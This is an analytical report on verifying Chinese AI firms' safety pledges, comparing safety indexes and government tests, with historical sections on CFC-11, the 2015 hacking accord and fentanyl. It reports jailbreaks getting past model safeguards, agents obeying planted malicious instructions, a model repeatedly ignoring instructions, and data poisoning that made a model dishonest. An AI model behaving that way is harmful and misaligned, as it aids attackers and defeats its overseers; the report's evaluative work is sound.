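The Chinese pledge is more official than the word "voluntary" implies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the pledge, and the ministry guides the alliance behind it. Singer notes that an earlier alliance pledge, from 2019 and 2020, laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore keep its promises because it expects them to become law.

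An expanded version followed on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) carries the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The framework adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and rewrites the sixth. Companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations, which brings the text closer to the Seoul commitments. But it drops the earlier wording about uncontrollable elements in agents.

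Similar wording can also hide different aims. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected to Singer's talk of consensus. It argued that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies can do and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, Huawei retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to be safer and, according to Business Today (2025), reported nearly 100% success in blocking politically sensitive content in ordinary use. The rate fell to about 40% when users disguised their requests. Huawei could fairly present this as safety testing under the second commitment, but a foreign government worried about cyberattacks would learn very little from it.

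### From a signature to an audit

Evidence that a company keeps its promises is stronger the less control the company has over that evidence. A signed commitment is the weakest evidence, because signing is easy and the document states only what the company intends to do.

A published safety framework is slightly stronger evidence. If it sets thresholds, outsiders can notice when the company departs from them, though publishing a framework does not prove that the company follows it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with published frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

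Outsiders can learn from a company's own reports what it has done, not only what it plans to do, but the company chooses what to include. When outsiders test released models themselves, they choose the questions and the developer cannot withhold a bad result. But these tests measure the product, while the Chinese pledges mostly concern the company's process. A model that does poorly may come from a company that tested it carefully and accepted the risk.

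Only an audit can check the process. An auditor could ask to see the red-team reports, meet the safety team and confirm that the company encrypts its data, which would show whether the company keeps its third and fourth commitments. But an audit belongs at the top of the ranking only if the auditor is independent. The private firms that ran China's air monitors took contracts from the cities whose air they measured, and an AI auditor that depends on its clients for work would have the same conflict of interest.

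### The argument over who has kept the promises

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers in October 2025, argued that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. It added that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025.

A reader called the article highly misleading, writing that the second round was only a plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other major companies had also published accounts on a CAICT website of how they had carried out the first round.

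The two sides are largely talking about different promises. The article's verdict concerns the Seoul commitments, which DeepSeek never signed, so nothing DeepSeek published about the Chinese pledge can refute it. Zhipu is the relevant company, but the evidence on it is inconsistent. In late 2025, a table by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's next assessment, in July 2026, found no published framework. The earlier entry may have relied on Zhipu's own account, as the table did for two other companies. The later finding is probably more reliable, which would make the article right about the central Seoul promise. The article refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that other Chinese firms joined after the summit, and the verdict on them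 is harder to check.

The fifth commitment in the Chinese pledge asks companies to disclose their safety measures, so a company that publishes an account of them has kept at least part of that commitment. CAICT's July 2025 announcement says that international participants at the conference praised how leading companies had carried out their voluntary commitments, and the results, which fits the claim that the companies had reported something.

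These disclosures are still only self-reporting, and CAICT is a sympathetic publisher. It runs the alliance's secretariat, leads the pledge and tests AI models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies register for these assessments voluntarily, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay away. The disclosures can show that a company has a safety team on paper, but not that the team has ever delayed a product.

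The July 2025 text, from the second round of commitments, calls itself a code of conduct, so it reads like a pledge rather than a work plan. CAICT's announcement lists no signatory companies, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it had backed away. CAICT said it would promote the new framework through disclosure and testing. The association whose name is on the framework could hardly enforce it, since AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own at the time.

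### How an independent panel graded them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives the fullest comparison of companies. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
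|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| **Zhipu (Z.ai)** | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
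| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The panel said that none of the three Chinese companies had a full framework and urged each to publish one. It wrote that their ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership, and the grades fit that explanation. Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades on current harms, where they beat Meta. That category includes watermarking, privacy and benchmark safety, and Chinese law covers much of it. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and which the law barely covers. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that binding rules have influenced them more than pledges have.

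The panel credited Zhipu with more openness than its Chinese peers and with some preparation for incidents. Alibaba disclosed more than Zhipu or DeepSeek about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions, and it splits safety work between its model team and its security team. The panel gave DeepSeek no such credit, but it may have overlooked some of the company's work, because DeepSeek did not answer the survey and a disclosure on a Chinese institute's website is easy to miss.

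The institute also has its own agenda. It gives a category to plans for preventing existential catastrophe, and companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that ignores these things loses marks without breaking any promise. The panel also called Zhipu's, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's deference to government guidance "complete passivity". Graylin found that many Chinese managers regard safety as the regulator's business, and they would dispute that judgement. One panel member, Yi Zeng, runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and is among the leaders of the association behind the 2025 framework, so the panel did not consist only of Western critics.

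Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey proves little by itself. By July 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu had responded, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek had not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In December, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that xAI and Zhipu had both shared more about how they assess risk. Both companies received an overall grade of D in that edition, but in the next xAI fell to F and Zhipu to D-.

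### What testers found in the models

The US government has tested Chinese models more often than any other outside body. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

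CAISI, the government centre that ran these tests, has a clear interest in the result. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the release to say that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The president's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is also American industry's main contact in the government. These interests may have affected which models and comparisons CAISI chose, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

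Later reports are less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes Zhipu's safeguards as mixed. CAISI asked the model 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, though 30 questions give only a rough rate. If a model complied with 20% of them, the margin of error from chance would be about 14 percentage points. GLM-5.2 also withstood the best of 31 public attacks on AI agents every time. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

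GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building software exploits step by step. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 seems to recognise a malicious question more readily than a harmful job presented as ordinary work. A tester who used only one kind of prompt would have rated it either fairly safe or not safe at all, depending on the kind.

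The comparison also favours the American models because CAISI tested them through their commercial services, with the developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. CAISI warns that Zhipu's own service might give different results. Both the downloadable model and Zhipu's service matter for checking the pledges, since the first commitment promises safety measures for open-source releases.

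One finding in the report bears directly on Zhipu's promise to tell the public about its models' capabilities and risks. The company published GLM-5.2's results on coding, but none on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. It may have described the risks in some other way, but it left an American agency to measure them.

Moonshot is a useful comparison because it signed neither pledge. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models, with their filters switched off, reached 28.5. If signing had made Zhipu more careful, GLM-5.2 should have refused where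 Kimi K3 did not, but neither refused. Comparing one model from each company cannot settle whether the pledge made a difference, but this comparison gives no sign that it did.

Scores from different reports are only roughly comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a public exploit-building benchmark in the joint test, but 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Capability results are also weak evidence of whether a company kept its promises, since no pledge forbids building a capable model. CAISI's (2026) estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier indicates how much damage weak safeguards could do, but not whether DeepSeek kept its commitments.

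### A promise under pressure

Zhipu's next model let outsiders see how a signatory handled a difficult decision. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen of Reuters add that it planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. A researcher they quote knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

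The company tested the model before releasing it, warned the public about a dangerous capability and took a precaution for an open release, in line with the first, second and fifth commitments. This was a clear improvement on the GLM-5.2 release two months earlier.

The weights came out two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and their report that Anthropic's own Claude models resisted the same attacks serves the company's interests. They also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

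Irregular, a private AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 independently of the rival developer and the government. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Irregular's business depends on demand for AI security, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but the overall picture would be wrong only if all three had made the same error.

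A company can keep the Chinese pledge and still release a dangerous model. The pledge requires little more than the testing, warning and delay that Zhipu carried out. The Seoul commitments call for thresholds, but Zhipu has not published one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay followed a rule, whether GLM-5.3 had exceeded a threshold, or what the two weeks of work had to achieve before release. Restricting functions to verified users protects only Zhipu's hosted service, not the downloaded weights.

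### Testing by organisations inside China

Some of the most systematic testing comes from China. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track 15 leading developers in China and abroad. It uses public benchmarks to test their models for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Each model gets scores for capability and safety, and the platform tracks a risk index for each area.

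The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index had risen over the past year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The results for individual model families are more useful for judging the pledges. In three of the four areas, the risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell, while Tencent's Hunyuan became steadily riskier in biology. All four developers had signed the Chinese pledge, and that year covered most of its first ten months, so the pledge did not stop Hunyuan's biology risk from rising.

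The American developers varied as much as the Chinese ones. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout, while the loss-of-control risk of xAI's Grok rose sharply, although xAI had signed the same safety commitments in Seoul as OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the American and Chinese families, only GPT and Claude consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 kinds of jailbreak.

The results depend heavily on the benchmark. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, but only 15% did on another set. Improvement on public benchmarks is also less convincing than improvement on CAISI's private tests.

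Later editions report mixed results. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse improved while safety on loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may also use a different scale, so researchers should not combine these figures in one series with the percentages from 2025.

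Concordia depends on good relations in China. It holds a safety forum at the government-backed Shanghai conference, publishes a regular report on AI safety in China, and wants Chinese developers to take AI risks seriously. It might therefore avoid embarrassing a company. But it did publish unflattering results for Tencent, and foreign readers can check its benchmark scores against their own.

Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia on a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to analyse Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used the British AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which should make the work easier to compare with foreign tests. The analysis set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which developers should suspend work or deployment. It found that no recent model had crossed a red line. This finding suits the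 laboratory, which is state-backed and decided where to set the lines. A later edition added 17 harder hacking scenarios and reported that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was false.

The laboratory did not sign the December 2024 pledge, but it has published the kind of framework the panel found missing at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

State testers sometimes publish unfavorable results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The description fits CAICT. If the think tank is CAICT, the institute that promotes the pledge has also produced evidence that the industry needs it. But a finding about "most" models does not show which signatories fell short.

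### Where each company stands

The table places the companies with the most public evidence on the ranking. Moonshot is there for comparison.

| Company | Pledges signed | Published framework | Reporting on itself | Tests by outsiders | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Seoul and Chinese | None, according to the 2026 index | Survey answers; public warning about GLM-5.3 | US and UK governments, SaferAI, Irregular, Anthropic | None known |
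| DeepSeek | Chinese | None, according to the 2026 index | Account of July 2025 on CAICT's site | US government, Concordia AI | None known |
| Alibaba | Chinese | None, according to the 2026 index | Some results on model misbehaviour | Concordia AI | None known |
| Tencent, MiniMax | Chinese | Not graded in the index | Unclear | Concordia AI | None known |
| Huawei | Chinese | Not graded in the index | Safety scores for its version of R1 | None known | None known |
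| Moonshot | Neither | Not graded in the index | Unclear | US and UK governments | None known |

ByteDance is hard to classify. In October 2026, almost two years after it signed, Concordia's newsletter reported that the company had a new safety department, which the first commitment requires. For most of the other ten signatories, the main evidence of safety work is the signature itself. Some may do careful work that they never publish, and Concordia's 15 developers may include a few of them.

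The columns do not measure how safe a company is. Zhipu has the most entries partly because it releases strong models openly, which attracts testers, and partly because it answers questions. A company that published nothing and released no weights would have an empty row and no unfavorable results. The newsletter also reported in October that Moonshot had curbed its models' use for hacking, so some companies act without having promised anything.

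### How foreign signatories compare

Chinese companies' failures to meet their safety commitments stand out less because some companies elsewhere also fall short. In the index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74 points and the five American-owned ones average 1.78, but xAI scores below Zhipu and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral comes last. Mistral signed the commitments in Seoul but, like Zhipu, has not published a full framework. In late 2025 the institute's table listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on xAI's own survey response, but by July 2026 the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

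The panel found that even the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published their promises in detail. If Zhipu abandoned an equivalent rule, nobody outside would notice, so counting broken promises would make the more open companies look worse.

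American companies' earlier pledges had a similar flaw. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies should disclose, without being asked, how they meet their public commitments, and do so in a form that others can verify. The accounts on CAICT's site may have met the disclosure part of that standard, but very few companies anywhere make their claims verifiable. The panel reported that the frameworks of the leading American developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, though someone will have to check that commitment too.

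## How China's compliance with earlier international commitments was judged

Foreign governments were checking the Chinese state's promises long before anyone checked those of its AI companies. Three very different examples are a treaty ban on a gas that destroys the ozone layer, an understanding with the United States against hacking for commercial gain, and a pledge to control fentanyl. In each case, outsiders had to infer whether China had complied. If it seemed not to have, they also had to ask whether the central government had broken its promise or had failed to control the people it was supposed to police.

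### CFC-11: a gas that should have been disappearing

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to stop producing chemicals that destroy ozone. China joined in 1991 and, like other developing countries, had until 2010 to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industrialised countries paid into a fund that helped factories switch to other chemicals, and China received the largest share. One of the banned gases, CFC-11, had been a standard ingredient for making the bubbles in the polyurethane foam used in refrigerators and insulation panels.

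Countries report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, and by their reports the world had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as less of it remains. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration at measuring stations far from industry fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

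A rough calculation shows why this pointed to new emissions:

**emissions = amount destroyed − fall in concentration**

The upper atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of the world's CFC-11 each year. In the decade after 2002, the air held around 247 parts per trillion, so without new emissions the concentration should have fallen by about 4.3 parts per trillion a year. It fell by only 2.1, so emissions must have added 2.2. By 2016 the concentration was near 230, and the expected annual fall was about 4.0. The actual fall was only 1.0, so emissions must have added 3.0, about a third more than before. For 2014 to 2016, the team's fuller model gives emissions of 67 gigagrams (67,000 tonnes) a year, up 25% from 54. The increase of 13 gigagrams has a margin of error of 5 either way.

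Montzka and colleagues then tested explanations that involved no cheating. Winds might have carried less CFC-11 up to the heights where it breaks down, which would slow the decline. In their climate simulations, such changes could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern had also widened by half, and the simulations reproduced this only when emissions rose.

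Old foam might also have started to leak faster, perhaps because builders were demolishing insulated buildings. But the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years, and demolition should have raised emissions in rich countries first, whereas American emissions were falling. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident when producing other chemicals, but only in small amounts. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

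The only clue to the location of the CFC-11 source came from the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. From 2013 on, the observatory's CFC-11 readings rose and fell with those of other industrial gases from that region, which they had not done before. This pointed to eastern Asia but did not identify a country.

### From a region to a foam factory

Two stations closer to China narrowed the search: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan. When the wind blows from a polluting area, their readings jump above the background level. Scientists use weather records to calculate where the air in each jump had been, then look for the map of emissions that would best reproduce all the readings. In 2019 scientists used this method to attribute about 7 gigagrams a year of the increase, between 40% and 60% of the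 global rise, to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Rigby, one of the scientists, calls this "a substantial fraction" in *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China*. The stations detect little from western China or much of the rest of Asia, so the method could not show where the remainder came from.

Investigators had already reached some of the factories. In June 2018, UN Environment (2018) reported that inquiries by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, pointed to eight factories in China. A refrigerator manufacturer told the newspaper that nobody had come to check what his factory was using, according to Cooling Post. A month later, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence against 18 companies in ten provinces. Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry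 still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

A trader who tells a possible customer that everyone uses CFC-11 is trying to sell it, so "most of the industry" may be an exaggeration. EIA calculated that Chinese foam makers emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year, well within the atmospheric study's range of 8,000 to 18,000 tonnes. But EIA knew that range before it made the calculation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Later laboratory tests, which found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated, are harder to dispute.

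### What Chinese inspectors found

China's position changed within months. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) traces this change through the treaty's meetings, some of which Yang attended. In July 2018 the Chinese delegation praised the atmospheric study but denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations" from unreliable sources. It said that officials had followed up on 19 companies and cleared nine, and that the others were still under investigation or awaiting test results. By August, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London was reporting that 12 companies had been cleared, one had been caught with CFC-11 and six cases were still open. In November China told the treaty's members that its monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak".

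China describes its own enforcement in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN circulated as received. Officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and tested products from 394 of them. Yang reports that ten of those tested had products containing CFC-11. Officials fined six of the ten a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan. They also demolished three hidden CFC-11 plants. One was behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province, and officials seized 43 tonnes of finished gas at the other two, in Henan province.

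From these figures alone, outsiders would have concluded that the problem was small. Three plants and ten foam makers look like isolated offenders, and 43 tonnes is about two days of the extra emissions that the air stations traced to eastern China. According to China Daily, officials had seized another 84 tonnes in 14 earlier CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. Yang argues that regulators had not expected CFC-11 to come back and so lacked detectors, procedures and suitable penalties, but the 14 earlier cases suggest that they had some warning.

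The next round of inspections shows how a rising count can be misleading. In the summer of 2019, officials tested products from 322 companies in 11 provinces and flagged 37, or 11%, compared with 2.5% the year before. Some of the 37 may have passed the laboratory retest that followed. Officials also had better portable detectors by then and were concentrating on the provinces where violations were most likely, so one would expect a higher share even if fewer companies were cheating.

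Measurements from air stations showed that eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions fell by about 10 gigagrams between 2014–2017 and 2019, to 5.0 gigagrams. That was at or slightly below the level before the cheating began. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* puts eastern China's share of the global fall at about 60%.

It is less certain that foreign exposure caused the fall. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests illegal production began to shrink in 2017 or 2018, so some of the decline may predate the May 2018 study. The manufacturer who spoke to the New York Times also said officials had told him about the harm to the atmosphere only the previous year, so there was some official activity before foreigners raised the alarm.

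There is strong evidence that factories in China produced a banned gas on a large scale for several years while official figures showed none, and that most of them then stopped. Yang notes that China nevertheless avoided a formal finding of breach and any penalty. Eastern China did not account for all of the extra emissions, and the University of Bristol reports that scientists want more stations to find any other source. The foam that factories made illegally still holds up to 112 gigagrams of gas, which will leak for decades.

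### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

Outsiders cannot detect the theft of designs by measuring the air, as they can with some emissions. On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Obama (2015) announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage, but not spying for military or diplomatic purposes. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases. A high-level dialogue would review the answers twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

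FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known test nine months later. Its report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), counted 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. American organisations owned 182 of the victims' networks. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014, and the number then fell steeply, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the fall at 90% in two years and cited security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping the promise.

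FireEye could count only the intrusions that it noticed, mostly on its customers' networks:

**intrusions seen = intrusions attempted successfully × chance that FireEye sees them**

The identity for published penalties also applies here, with a private company in place of the regulator. If FireEye's chance of noticing an intrusion had halved over the two years, a 90% fall in sightings would mean an 80% fall in intrusions. Only a tenfold loss of visibility could account for the whole decline. Some loss is likely, since one group switched to tools that were harder to detect after a report exposed its main tool in late 2014. But a tenfold loss across 72 groups with different methods is hard to believe, so Chinese hacking of the kind that FireEye could see probably dropped sharply.

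Press coverage overstated the fall in the number of active Chinese hacking groups. FCW compared the 13 groups active between September 2015 and June 2016 with the 60 to 70 that FireEye had tracked in 2013, but the 13 included only groups that had broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Other Chinese groups were attacking targets in Russia and around the Pacific at the same time.

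The agreement seems unlikely to have been the main cause, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama's announcement. FireEye noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit. Officials may have ordered it to avoid embarrassment, but it came in the middle of a longer decline.

At least two other causes fit the dates of the decline in Chinese hacking better. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* says some in the Obama administration saw the decline that followed as proof that their approach worked. Meanwhile Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. An officer who stole designs for a company on the side would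 have had good reason to stop. This earlier crackdown could explain why the decline began, but the new military branch for cyber operations cannot, because it was created only on 31 December 2015.

FireEye credited a mixture of these pressures and the wide exposure of Chinese hacking. It had a stake in crediting exposure, since its own 2013 report on an army hacking unit was the most famous example. But its finding that hacking had declined is more credible because a company that sells protection against hackers gains little from reporting fewer of them.

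### Did China break the promise later?

Even a well-documented break-in may not show that China broke its promise, because that depends on the purpose of the theft. FireEye described a group that collected files on navigation software inside an American technology company in early 2016, apparently ready to copy them out. Both an air force and a manufacturer could use navigation software, so an outsider would have to know who in China received the files to tell what the theft was for.

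In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group known as APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The hackers had allegedly broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that this violated China's 2015 commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain, which had a similar agreement with China, made the same accusation that day, according to SecurityWeek. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless and a serious breach of international norms (Miller Politics, *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*).

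As evidence of commercial purpose, Rosenstein said that many victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had marked for growth. This is suggestive, but the plan covers ten broad sectors of advanced manufacturing, and hackers interested in military technology would have targeted many of the same companies. He also said that over 90% of the department's economic espionage cases in the previous seven years involved China. Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so this figure reflects their priorities as well as the hackers' behaviour. No court has tested the evidence because the two defendants have not stood trial.

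Commercial theft may have moved from the army to civilian intelligence as the army reorganised, which would reconcile the decline in FireEye's count with the later charges. The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, while the men charged in 2018 allegedly worked with civilian intelligence. The army's withdrawal would have shown up in FireEye's count before the civilian activity that replaced it. This is an inference from two sets of allegations, and the evidence that might confirm it is in the files of intelligence agencies.

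It is also unclear how much of the hacking the Chinese government controls. FireEye doubted that it directed all 72 groups equally, since they ranged from soldiers and contractors to patriotic volunteers and criminals. The word "knowingly" makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility for the less official ones. But intelligence services are part of the state, so if the ministry did direct APT10, Beijing could not claim that it was unable to find the offenders. On balance, visible hacking fell for a time, the agreement probably contributed little to the fall, and a later breach is plausible but has not been publicly proved.

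### Fentanyl: a promise to enforce a rule at home

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, was by then killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. The US government wanted China to adopt stricter domestic laws. China had been banning fentanyl and its chemical relatives one at a time, 25 substances in all, so chemists could avoid the bans by changing one part of the molecule. In December 2018 Xi promised Donald Trump in Buenos Aires that China would control the whole family. Since 1 May 2019 Chinese law has covered any substance that differs from fentanyl in certain listed ways, including ones that nobody has made yet.

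Outsiders could easily verify that China had announced its fentanyl rule, but not that it was enforcing it. The strongest evidence of enforcement came from American customs. Before 2019, buyers could order fentanyl from Chinese sellers online and receive it by post. After the rule took effect, direct shipments from China nearly vanished from American seizure records. Chinese officials have since cited this as proof that they kept their promise.

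The Chinese rule may not deserve all the credit. An American law of October 2018 required foreign postal services to send electronic data on parcels in advance, which made the post riskier for traffickers regardless of what Chinese police did. Mexican criminal groups had also begun making their own fentanyl before the rule. Chinese court records add little evidence of enforcement. In November 2019 a court in Xingtai, Hebei province, convicted nine people in a case that began with an American tip-off. The case was a sign of cooperation, but the crimes predated the rule, so the convictions could not show how officials were enforcing it.

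Meanwhile the total amount of fentanyl reaching the United States appeared to grow. US Customs and Border Protection seized about 2,800 pounds in the 2019 fiscal year and about 27,000 in 2023, nearly all of it at the Mexican border. These weights exaggerate the increase, because packets mailed from China were often more than 90% pure, while powder from Mexico was often about 10% pure. Customs officers also had more scanners by 2023. But better equipment cannot explain why deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, doubled from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 73,000 in 2023.

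Traffickers had switched from buying the finished drug from China to buying precursors, the chemicals Mexican laboratories use to make it. The 2019 promise did not cover precursors, so China could keep it while Chinese chemical companies supplied the trade. As governments controlled each precursor, sellers switched to the chemicals used to make it. The table shows how long China took to act after the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to control each group of precursors.

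| Precursors | UN vote | Chinese control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPP and 4-ANPP | March 2017 | February 2018 | 11 months |
| 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl | March 2022 | September 2024 | 30 months |
| 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone | March 2024 | July 2025 | 16 months |

The longest gap, 30 months, coincided with the worst period in US-China relations. In August 2022 China suspended cooperation with the US on drugs in retaliation for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Cooperation resumed after Xi met Joe Biden in California in November 2023, and the second group of controls followed ten months later. Bureaucratic delay may account for part of the gap, since these chemicals also have lawful uses and regulators had to consult industry. But China openly suspended cooperation over Taiwan, which shows that its efforts depend partly on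 politics.

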